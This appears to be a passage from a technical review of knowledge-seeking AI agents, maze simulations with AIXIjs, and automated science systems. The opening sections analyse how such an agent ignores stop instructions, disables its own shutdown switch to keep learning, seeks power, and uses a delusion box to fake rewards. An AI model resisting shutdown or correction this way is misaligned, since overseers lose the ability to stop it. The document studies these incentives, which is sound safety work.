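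KL-KSA has no rewards, so nobody can use rewards to correct it. If someone tells it to stop, it treats the instruction as an observation about that person. It can run an experiment even if it predicts perfectly that the person will object.

Restoring a reward for good behavior would give the agent a reason to stop, but it would also bring back the incentive to use a delusion box. Another option is to let the agent choose the most informative experiment from an approved list. The agent would be only as safe as the experiments on the list, and it would learn nothing that requires an experiment outside it.

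### Curiosity and control

A knowledge-seeker might also try to gain power. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that agents can seek power out of curiosity, not only to secure later rewards. They use a measure called empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. An agent has high empowerment if it can bring about many different outcomes that it can tell apart. They warn that an AI scientist that seeks truth purely out of intellectual curiosity could also seek power.

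Hayashi and Takahashi analyze Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They reinterpret one term in its objective, the divergence between its policy and the optimal one, as part of an approximation to empowerment. This divergence shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment. However, this shows only that the approximation becomes accurate for the optimal policy, not that the optimal policy leads to the states with the most control. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

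Empowerment also differs from what KL-KSA maximizes. Suppose one room has eight buttons, and the agent already knows that each opens a different door. Its empowerment there is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but it expects to learn nothing from pressing them. A second room has a single button that the agent must press, and it expects to gain 0.5 bits of information from the result. Its empowerment there is zero because it has no choice, but KL-KSA prefers the second room if the first leads to nothing new.

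Even so, KL-KSA has a simpler reason to seek control, which is that control often leads to information. In the earlier example, the agent unlocks the cabinet to reach a better instrument, though unlocking it teaches the agent nothing. It would acquire money, energy or computers for the same reason, if its hypotheses linked them to better experiments.

Avoiding traps can also mean resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent can gain 0.5 bits per step for 10 steps, but someone will switch it off for good after the third. If it leaves the switch alone, it gains 1.5 bits. If it first spends two steps disabling the switch, it can then gain all 5 bits. An undiscounted KL-KSA that looks more than five steps ahead disables the switch, because being off is as bad for its learning as any other trap.

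Ring and Orseau find a related incentive when the environment can rewrite an agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so under some simplifying conditions its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A knowledge-seeker must also protect its code, but survival alone is not enough, because it gains nothing more once it fully understands its world.

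KL-KSA therefore has less reason to resist shutdown as it runs out of things to learn, while the reward-seeker's reason never weakens. However, no single time limit on this decline holds in all computable environments.

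## Tests in small simulated worlds

No computer can run KL-KSA, AIXI or their relatives exactly. Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions in small mazes, using AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. The simplified agents consider far fewer hypotheses, look only six steps ahead and judge plans from a sample of possible futures. The simplified KL-KSA also uses a modified utility function that is faster to calculate. Any of these changes can alter what an agent does, so an unexpected result may come from the approximation rather than from the agent's goal.

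### The maze and two models of it

The standard maze has 10×10 tiles, and the agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stand still, and it observes only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. One tile has a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. Each step on an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can recognize it only by standing on it until it gives a reward.

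Listing every possible maze is impractical. If each tile of a 6×6 grid can be either empty or a wall, there are already 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, mazes. Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave the agents one of two much smaller models:

- In the location model, the agent knows the layout, the payment probability and that there is exactly one dispenser. Only the dispenser's location is unknown, which leaves at most 100 hypotheses.
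- In the tile model, the agent has to discover the layout too. It keeps separate beliefs about each tile, so finding one dispenser tells it nothing about the other tiles. After n visits to a tile without a payment, it considers the tile empty with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.92 after ten visits.

The entropy of the tile model takes too long to calculate exactly, so Aslanides rescales the tiles' probabilities of being a dispenser to sum to one and uses the entropy of the result instead. This substitute falls to zero once the agent is certain where a single dispenser is, but it can miss other learning. For example, it stays at 6.64 bits when the agent learns enough to lower the probability for each of 100 tiles from 0.5 to 0.01. KL-KSA with the tile model therefore uses only a rough approximation of expected information gain.

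### Planning with 600 simulated futures

Five actions and 48 conceivable percepts give about 190 trillion sequences over six steps, although most of them are impossible in a maze. The agents sample from these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 600 futures before each decision. For each simulated percept, the program draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and uses it to generate the percept. It then updates the weights inside the simulation, so a plan can account for what the agent would learn along the way. The agent takes the action with the highest average utility.

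To decide which action to simulate next, the search rescales each action's average utility so far to a standard range and adds a bonus. The bonus is C · √(ln T / Tₐ), where T is the number of simulations that have reached this situation, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant. With C = 1 and T = 600, an action tried 20 times has a bonus of 0.57 and one tried 400 times has a bonus of 0.13. The search therefore chooses the less-tried action unless its rescaled average is at least 0.44 lower.

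A horizon of six steps is short, since with the discount factor of 0.99 used in these tests it covers only 6 percent of the total discounted value. BayesExp and Thompson sampling also use six steps in place of their effective horizons. Aslanides notes that the effective horizons are essential to the proofs that both agents are asymptotically optimal. The tests therefore cannot confirm those theorems.

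Aslanides tested the planner using an agent that already knew its world, so any failures came from planning rather than learning. With very few simulations, the agent never found the dispenser, and about 400 per decision seemed to be a realistic minimum. In another world, it could take a reward of 4 immediately or wait six steps for 1,000. It took the small reward with C at 0.01, reliably earned the large one with C between 0.05 and 0.5, and earned the large one only some of the time with C at 1 or more.

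Aslanides also saves time by setting KL-KSA's utility to the negative entropy of its weights after each step, rather than the fall in entropy during that step, and argues that this doesn't change the agent's choices. That is true for one-step plans, but over several steps the sum of the negative entropies favors early gains. In the earlier example with the locked cabinet, unlocking it and then measuring leaves entropies of 1 and 0 bits, for a total of 1. Testing twice leaves 0.469 and 0.258 bits on average, for a total of 0.727. The simplified agent would therefore test twice, although KL-KSA would unlock the cabinet and then measure, and so learn more.

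### A utility without an upper limit

The search can rescale utilities only if their smallest and largest possible values are known. The Square agent's utility lies between −1 and 0. If KL-KSA's prior is uniform, its utility lies between 0 and the prior's entropy, which is 6.64 bits for 100 hypotheses. The Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit.

Aslanides had to choose a limit arbitrarily and set it at 1,000 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The agent almost never encounters anything so improbable, but such a high limit makes ordinary differences in utility tiny after rescaling. If one action yields 3 bits per step and another 1 bit, their rescaled values differ by only 0.002. The bonus for an action with 120 of the 600 simulations is 0.23, so the search divides its simulations almost evenly and uses most of them on unpromising futures. If the limit is too low,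 one very improbable percept can give an action such a high value that the bonus no longer directs any simulations elsewhere.

### Noise and exploration

The score for knowledge-seeking agents was the percentage of reachable tiles they had visited. In one test, Aslanides put a noisy tile, which produced random percepts, next to the starting position. The Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch the noise instead of exploring, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

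In the standard maze, the dispenser is the only source of noise. After 200 steps, the agents had visited the following percentages of the maze, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the location model, a single reward reveals the dispenser's location and leaves nothing else to learn. The next reward is still uncertain, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser. KL-KSA expects no information from any action, so it acts at random and wanders around the maze, which accounts for some of its 11-point lead over the Square agent. The lead is also only a little more than twice its standard error, because an agent that finds the dispenser early stops its deliberate exploration.

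With the tile model, KL-KSA still has something to learn after it finds the dispenser. It leads the Square agent by 12 points, about eleven times the standard error. The Shannon agent trails the Square agent by 14 points, but this gap is harder to interpret because Aslanides suspects that the arbitrary limit on the Shannon agent's utility distorted its planning.

Aslanides and colleagues show one run of KL-KSA with the tile model. By step 36 it had found the dispenser. It ignored the reward and was still exploring at step 172, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze. It kept gaining a little information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how often the tile gives a reward. In the maze that Aslanides used for the averages, KL-KSA had on average visited more than 90 percent of the tiles after only 100 steps.

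All 50 runs took place in the same maze, so the standard errors reflect randomness in the rewards and the planning but not differences between mazes. The score counts visits, not correct predictions. An agent could visit every tile once and still be unsure where the dispenser is, because the dispenser gives no reward on one step in four.

### How the model changes the result

The choice of model also affects reward-seeking agents. AIXI explored more with the tile model than with the location model, because it still expected to find other dispensers after finding the first. Aslanides and colleagues report that it performed significantly better with the tile model because it was less likely to get stuck with a poor option. But Aslanides had earlier reported a considerably lower average reward with this model, because the agent had more to learn and sometimes left the only dispenser to look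 for others. Extra exploration could improve or worsen performance, and neither account explains why the results differ.

In a larger maze with several dispensers, AIXI with the tile model settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the best one. Aslanides also tested a dogmatic prior, which had an even stronger effect. It made the agent believe that the adjacent tiles were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever, whereas the penalty for waiting was 1. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the entire run.

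Another agent always acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list until a percept refutes it. Its list started with dispenser locations near the starting corner. When the dispenser gave a reward at every step and one of the first locations on the list was correct, the agent collected much more reward than AIXI with a uniform prior. When the dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75, the agent spent the entire run on the first tile, because each step without a reward made that location less probable but could never rule it out.

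With the location model, both entropy-seeking agents earned more reward than AIXI. They were not designed to seek reward, but they stayed on the dispenser once they found it because it was the only source of noise. Aslanides had expected that no Bayesian agent with the same prior would earn more than AIXI. Increasing AIXI's simulations to 2,000 per decision did not help. Aslanides thought a programming error was unlikely and left the result unexplained.

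Part of the answer may be that AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior, but the dispenser was in the same corner in every run. The six-step horizon further weakens the optimality guarantee. A fairer test would draw a new location from the prior for each run.

AIXIjs also includes a version of the delusion box. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every percept contains a reward of about 10¹⁶. AIXI searched for the dispenser until this tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile. Aslanides reports no run in which a knowledge-seeking agent could use such a tile, so the demonstration supports Ring and Orseau's argument only for reward-seekers.

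### Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling did poorly in the standard maze. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. The agent picks a possible location, walks there and waits for the rest of its six steps, even though four steps without a reward rule out a location with more than 99 percent confidence. If the location is more than six steps away, none of the agent's plans reach the reward, and it does nothing useful.

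Part of this gap was due to how the test limited computation. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis instead of the whole mixture, so each of its simulations takes less computation. When Aslanides and colleagues gave Thompson sampling and AIXI 100 milliseconds per action each and a horizon of ten steps, the gap narrowed.

Cohen and colleagues used AIXIjs to compare Thompson sampling with BayesExp and Inq, the two agents that add information-seeking to AIXI. They again used a single dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75, with 50 runs, 600 simulations and a horizon of six steps. The horizon also limited Inq's expeditions to six steps. In 10×10 mazes, the three agents earned similar rewards. In 20×20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

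The likely reason is again the short horizon. Without walls, 28 tiles would be within six steps of the starting corner, which is 28 percent of the smaller maze but only 7 percent of the larger one. At the start, Thompson sampling therefore usually picks a location too far away to plan for. Cohen and colleagues explain that it then acts randomly, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new tiles.

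They conclude that seeking information is a practical way to explore when the list of hypotheses is manageable. They also point out that good exploration in a maze is "just about visiting new states". A much simpler agent that always walked to the nearest unvisited tile might therefore have done equally well, but the comparison did not include one. The comparison also could not show the advantage of Inq's stronger guarantee over BayesExp's, because that advantage concerns what happens as the number of steps grows without limit.

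### A missing comparison

Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments for their 2013 paper and reported that KL-KSA behaved as expected. The later maze tests mostly check for expected behavior too. For example, the noisy tile trapped entropy-seeking agents, as it was designed to do. This shows that the programs behave as their formulas imply, even with crude planning, but not how common such traps are or how much faster KL-KSA learns in worlds that weren't designed to illustrate its strengths.

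Neither Aslanides and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues compared an experimenter with a passive learner in the same maze. All their agents chose their own actions. The closest comparison was with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that in this test acted at random 5 percent of the time. Its average reward was still negative after 200 steps, because it rarely found the dispenser. It also could not distinguish between tiles that had the same pattern of surrounding walls, so its failure cannot be attributed to random exploration alone.

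A proper comparison would give both learners the same prior and the same number of percepts, but the passive learner would need different data from the experimenter's. Bayes' rule depends only on the actions and percepts in the history, so the two learners would have identical beliefs if they had the same records. The passive learner's data could come from a fixed position, a random walk or randomly chosen tiles, for example.

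This choice could decide the result. Suppose the maze has 100 open tiles and the learners use the location model. A learner that stays on an empty starting tile can rule out only that tile, so it never finds the dispenser. A learner that receives a percept from a random tile at each step needs about 133 steps on average to see the first payment. An experimenter that could jump to any tile would visit each one once before starting again, and would need about 84 steps, which is 37 percent fewer. The reduction is modest because each visit tests only one location, as with the single marble in a row of boxes.

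In the real maze, the experimenter also has to walk to the tiles it chooses. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) points out that an agent with a body cannot always reach the most informative data directly and may need to coordinate several actions to get there. Comparing the experimenter with a learner that sees randomly chosen tiles would therefore mix the benefit of choosing with the effect of having to travel. A random walk through the same maze would be a fairer source of passive data, because both learners could then move only one tile per step.

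The test would also need a better score than tiles visited. KL-KSA's main theorem concerns predictions about actions the agent does not take, so one could give both learners the same untried plans and measure the divergence between their predictions and the true probabilities. The score would be the number of steps each learner needs to reach a given accuracy, averaged over many mazes. To show where experimenting helps, the test should include some worlds in which one good measurement rules out half of the hypotheses and some in which watching works as well as experimenting. In very small worlds, the program could calculate the best plan exactly, so that search errors would not affect the comparison.

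## Experiment design in automated science and the limit of real time

Automated science systems have long chosen experiments for how well they distinguish rival theories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of experiments. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish among them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the hypotheses' probabilities. Two systems from 2026 add a language model that proposes new theories as results come in. Tests of one of these systems compare a learner that chooses its observations with one that receives random ones, a comparison that the maze experiments lacked.

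### A search for chemical rate laws

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a program that looks for mechanistic models, which represent how a system works and so predict what an intervention would do. The program repeats four steps:

1. Fit every candidate model to all the data so far and weight it by how well it explains them.
2. Find the experiment on which the weighted models disagree most.
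3. Run that experiment and add the result to the data.
4. Check the errors of the leading model. If they are too large, ask a language model for new candidates, fit those too, and drop the candidates with the lowest weights.

The language model only proposes candidates. Ordinary numerical routines calculate the fits, the weights, the choice of experiment and the predictions.

The main test has 57 simulated chemical reactions. Each has a hidden formula that gives the reaction's initial rate from seven quantities, including four concentrations, the temperature and the acidity. The agent starts with three fixed observations, nine textbook formulas and up to 12 proposals from the language model, and then chooses 22 experiments one at a time. It passes if it predicts the rate under new conditions to within a set error.

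With 25 observations, the agent passed in 78.4 percent of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that combines a language model with an automated search for formulas, passed in 15.8 percent. The two systems differ in many ways, so this gap does not show how much the choice of experiments contributed. To measure that, Murphy ran the agent on 12 of the reactions with either chosen or random experiments. After 15 observations, the squared prediction error with chosen experiments was 31 percent of the error with random ones under one method of weighting the models, and 13 percent under another. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 13 to 70 percent and 6 to 29 percent, but both exclude equal performance.

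These results compare errors after equal numbers of observations, so one can only estimate how many experiments the agent saved. If the error from random experiments fell in inverse proportion to their number, it would take about 48 random observations to match 15 chosen ones under the first method, and 114 under the second. The true numbers could be very different, because the error can drop suddenly when a better formula is added to the list. The advantage is much larger than the few percent that active learning gained on real data, but the simulated measurements have only 1 percent noise.

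The growing list also improved results. Murphy tested a version restricted to the nine textbook formulas as well. Both versions passed every run on the nine reactions that follow those formulas, but on the other 48, the version with a language model had a pass rate 39.6 percentage points higher after 15 observations.

### When chosen experiments gave no advantage

In another of Murphy's tests, the agent placed probes on a plane to find out how many hidden sources emitted a signal. Its predictions were as accurate when the probes were placed at random as when it chose their positions. In a variant, the agent also tried to learn the sources' positions, and its results were unstable and worse than with random probes. The predicted signal is enormous close to a source, so a few candidate positions produced extreme predictions, and the agent kept placing probes beside the same supposed source.

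This can happen because the agent does not calculate expected information gain exactly, but uses the weighted variance of the models' predictions, which takes less computation. Suppose four models are equally probable and a measurement has a typical error of 1. In experiment A the models predict 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the result almost certainly identifies the true one and provides about 2 bits of information. In experiment B they predict 0, 0, 0 and 100, so the result only shows whether the fourth model is true and provides about 0.81 bits. The variance is 125 for A and 1,875 for B, so the agent prefers B. As Murphy points out, information gain can never exceed the entropy of the models' weights, but the variance has no upper limit.

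The best experiments also depend on which learner will use the data. Murphy had a language model predict reaction rates directly from past observations, without fitting any formula. Its predictions were slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those the agent had chosen. The agent's experiments distinguish between explicit formulas, and these are not necessarily the most useful examples for a learner that works without formulas.

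Murphy's tests on simulated diabetes patients and simulated neurons compare prediction methods, and do not include a version with randomly chosen experiments. In the patient test, the agent predicted blood glucose much better than simpler statistical methods did, but only matched them on insulin levels, which are easier to predict.

### Theories of human judgment

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built Auto-Psych, a system for experiments on people. It works on three questions: which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, which picture a speaker means by a single word, and whether a number belongs to the same group as some examples.

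An outer loop designs the experiments. It starts with several published theories, written as programs that predict the probability of each response. It simulates responses from each theory and builds a set of stimuli by repeatedly adding the one that most increases the set's expected information gain. It then publishes the experiment online and recruits paid participants.

An inner loop looks for better theories. It fits every theory to the data, and a critic agent writes eight statistical tests for patterns that the best theory gets wrong. Theorist agents see the tests that the theory failed and propose six new theories, first in words and then as code. After up to five rounds, the system discards theories that predict clearly worse than the best one and passes at most eight to the next experiment.

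Prystawski and colleagues ran the system three times on each question, with three experiments per run. For the coin flips, 359 people gave 23,104 responses. On all three questions, the best new theory predicted people's responses better than any of the starting theories. In simulations where a withheld theory generated the responses, the system found models closer to that theory than any of the remaining starting theories were.

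None of these discovery runs was compared with a run that used random stimuli, so they don't show how many experiments were saved. For the number question, this comparison would need no new participants, because the system drew its 22,680 responses from an existing set of 272,700. One could repeat the runs with randomly selected stimuli and count the responses needed to reach the same accuracy.

A follow-up experiment on the picture question included random stimuli to test finished theories rather than to find new ones. It had 156 displays chosen for information gain and 156 random ones, with about 7,200 responses to each set. The table shows how much better each run's best theory predicted the responses than the best starting theory did, measured as a difference in total log probability, with one standard error.

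| Best theory from | Chosen displays | Random displays |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 142.2 ± 26.7 | 55.7 ± 22.3 |
| Run 2 | 26.5 ± 21.0 | −18.4 ± 11.4 |
| Run 3 | 28.8 ± 19.8 | 31.9 ± 11.5 |

For run 1, the lead is 5.3 standard errors on the chosen displays and 2.5 on the random ones. Reaching 5.3 with random displays would take roughly 700 of them instead of 156, about 4.5 times as many. For run 3, the random displays gave the stronger evidence. The theory from run 2 did slightly better than the starting theory on the chosen displays and slightly worse on the random ones, but neither difference is clear. Displays that make theories disagree are not typical, so a lead on them may not carry over to ordinary displays.

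Prystawski and colleagues also cite simulations by Dubova and colleagues in which random experiments sometimes led to better estimates of the truth than experiments chosen to distinguish between theories. This may be because none of those theories was true.

### Theories that nobody has proposed

KL-KSA with a universal prior has every computable environment on its list from the start, while both 2026 systems have a short list of theories that grows as they work. Each system's weights add up to one over the theories currently listed, and Murphy notes that the Model Discovery Agent reserves no probability for models that nobody has proposed. Expected information gain therefore measures expected progress in choosing among the listed theories, and it gives no credit for an observation that would show all of them to be wrong.

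Suppose the locked box contains a steel ball, but the agent's list has only the marble and the scarf. The agent can shake the box or hold a compass next to it. A shake yields 0.28 bits of information, because the two theories disagree about the rattle. The compass yields none, because both theories predict that the needle will stay still. The agent therefore keeps shaking. The steel ball rattles as often as a marble would, so the agent becomes almost certain of the marble and predicts the shakes correctly. Checking its past errors therefore reveals no need for new theories. An experimenter who chose between the two actions at random would try the compass within two steps on average and see the needle move.

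One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", that gives every result even odds. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.1 and the other two hypotheses start with 0.45 each. After ten shakes with eight rattles, the marble hypothesis has a weight of 0.97 and "something else" has 0.03. The agent expects to gain 0.010 bits from another shake and 0.085 bits from the compass, so it uses the compass. When the needle moves, all the weight shifts to "something else", which shows that the list is incomplete but not what is missing. The remedy also depends on what the catch-all predicts. If it gave a moving needle a probability of only one in a thousand, the agent would expect to gain about 0.0002 bits from the compass and would keep shaking.

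Checking for errors after each experiment helps only if the experiments reach conditions where the theories fail. In the chemistry test, the check uses the median error so that a few outliers do not trigger a search for new formulas. Murphy acknowledges that this can also delay the search after a single informative failure.

The limited list of theories also limits how much information an experiment can appear to provide. In its first coin-flip experiment, Auto-Psych compares four theories, so even a perfect experiment could provide only 2 bits. The experiment has 64 pairs of sequences, with 40 responses to each. When the system finds no other pair that would measurably increase the total, it fills the remaining places with the pairs for which a single response is most informative. Responses to these extra pairs may still reveal a pattern that no theory explains, but the 2-bit limit does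 not account for that possibility. For the picture question, the system also sets minimum shares for several types of display, which prevents it from concentrating on one type.

Adding a theory to the agent's list can undo apparent progress. If two theories have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent's uncertainty is 0.08 bits. If someone then proposes a third theory that explains the data as well as the leading one, the uncertainty rises to 1.04 bits without any new observation. When the list keeps growing, there is no fixed limit on the total information the agent can expect to gain, so the convergence proof for KL-KSA does not cover these systems.

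Good experiments cannot correct an assumption that all the listed theories share. In Murphy's neuron test, the true cells have random fluctuations in their ion channels, the pores that carry electric current across the membrane. Murphy compared models with and without these fluctuations on the same recordings. In one example with ten recordings, the prediction error was 0.38 with the fluctuations included and 7.41 without them. In a separate demonstration with strong fluctuations, ignoring them led to high confidence in the wrong mechanism.

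King describes the related problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. The problem goes back to early discovery programs and remains unsolved. A language model can propose more theories than a fixed library contains, but it may repeatedly overlook the same kinds. Prystawski and colleagues warn that scientists who rely on the same theorist agents could miss good alternatives that those agents are unlikely to suggest.

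### Bits per hour and bits per dollar

In the theorems about KL-KSA, time is measured in steps, which have no fixed length in Hutter's model. If every step lasts one minute, an experiment that takes a day occupies 1,440 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a result worth 1 bit at the end of the day is worth about 10⁻⁶⁶ bits now, so the agent would prefer almost any quick observation. With a factor of 0.999, the same result is worth 0.24 bits.

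A system that counts each experiment as one step ignores these differences in duration. Suppose a laboratory can run one of three experiments.

| Experiment | Expected gain | Duration | Cost | Bits per hour | Bits per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence a genome | 1.5 bits | 24 hours | $1,000 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| Run a chemical assay | 0.2 bits | 1 hour | $200 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grow a cell culture | 0.9 bits | 72 hours | $50 | 0.013 | 1.8 |

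Sequencing is best per experiment, the assay is best per hour, and the culture is best per dollar. The ranking that matters depends on whether the laboratory is short of samples, time or money.

These rates apply only to the first run of each experiment. The earlier test, which is right nine times in ten, yields less information with each repetition. But if it takes an hour and a perfect measurement takes a day, three tests yield 0.862 bits in three hours, most of what the measurement would yield in 24.

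The experiment that yields the most information per hour is not always the best choice before a deadline. With ten hours left, a six-hour experiment worth 3 bits has a higher rate than a ten-hour experiment worth 4 bits. But if nothing else fits into the remaining four hours, the longer experiment yields more information in total.

Many laboratories that automate the choice of experiments are used mainly to optimize or explore within a defined domain, rather than to identify a theory. In these self-driving laboratories, each set of results determines the next experiments. King traces them to Eve, Adam's successor, which searched for new drugs. A search for a drug can stop once a compound works, even if several theories about why it works remain open. King adds that most current AI systems for science automate only one task, and that the main difficulty is combining them into a complete cycle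 of research.

### Running experiments in parallel

A laboratory can save time by running several experiments at once, but it must then choose them all before seeing any of their results. In the earlier search among 1,024 possible marble counts, one scale finds the answer in 10 readings. If each reading takes a day, using several identical boxes and scales can shorten the search. Each day, the scales' settings divide the remaining range into equal parts, and the results show which part contains the count.

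| Scales in use at once | Days | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

With 31 scales the search takes a fifth of the time but about six times as many readings. When earlier results help little in choosing later experiments, working in parallel requires almost no extra experiments. If the agent looking for one marble in 1,024 closed boxes opens 32 per day, on average it opens about 528 boxes instead of 512 but finishes in 16 or 17 days.

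The two highest-scoring experiments in a batch may also be copies of the same test, and running both yields less than twice the gain of running one. Auto-Psych therefore evaluates each stimulus together with those it has already selected.

Auto-Psych's coin-flip experiments show how much time parallel work can save. Each experiment collects 2,560 responses from about 40 participants, who take 5.5 minutes on average and receive $1.40 each, or about $56 in total. Testing them one after another would take almost four hours. But the system cannot revise its theories until all these responses are in, and each run has only three experiments. The Model Discovery Agent updates its models after every reaction, but runs 22 experiments in sequence.

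Collecting data is not always the slowest part of the cycle. Auto-Psych's theorist agents have 30 minutes for each proposal on the coin-flip question. The agents in a round work in parallel, but five rounds can still take two and a half hours. That is much longer than a participant needs, although recruitment also takes time.

### Simulation and the physical clock

A simulation of a theory shows what the theory predicts, but not whether the theory is true. An ideal Bayesian agent already knows the consequences of all its hypotheses, so it would learn nothing from simulating them. Real systems have to calculate these consequences, and simulation helps them avoid wasting physical experiments. In the chemistry test, the Model Discovery Agent evaluates 48 candidate experiments before each experiment it runs, a total of 1,056 candidates for 22 experiments.

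An accurate simulator can sometimes replace a physical experiment. Murphy's virtual patients come from a modified version of a diabetes simulator. US regulators accepted the original simulator in place of animal trials for early tests of insulin control. Each experiment simulates six hours, so the six experiments used for each patient would take at least 36 hours with a real person.

Repeating a simulation cannot correct an error in the simulator. If every run reproduces the same mistake, more runs add no information, unlike a second physical test with independent errors.

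Faster computers speed up only part of the research cycle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, or about 4,000-fold in six years. They add that AI's interfaces with the physical world will also matter greatly. A laboratory that needs two days to analyze results and plan, and five days to grow a culture, would complete 52 cycles a year. If the whole 4,000-fold gain went into speed, planning would take less than a minute, but the laboratory would still complete only 73 cycles a year. To go faster, it would need a culture that grows more quickly or a different experiment.

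More laboratories can run more cultures at the same time, but a five-day culture still takes five days. A trial of whether a treatment prevents a disease for five years takes five years, however many patients join it. An earlier measurement can provide part of the answer if the theories connect it to the later outcome. If a blood marker after one month predicts the five-year outcome correctly nine times in ten, and the two outcomes are equally probable beforehand, the marker provides 0.531 bits of information almost five years before the trial can provide the full 1 bit. The marker has this value only if the connection is real, and if every theory on the list wrongly assumes that it is, repeating the marker measurement will not reveal the mistake.
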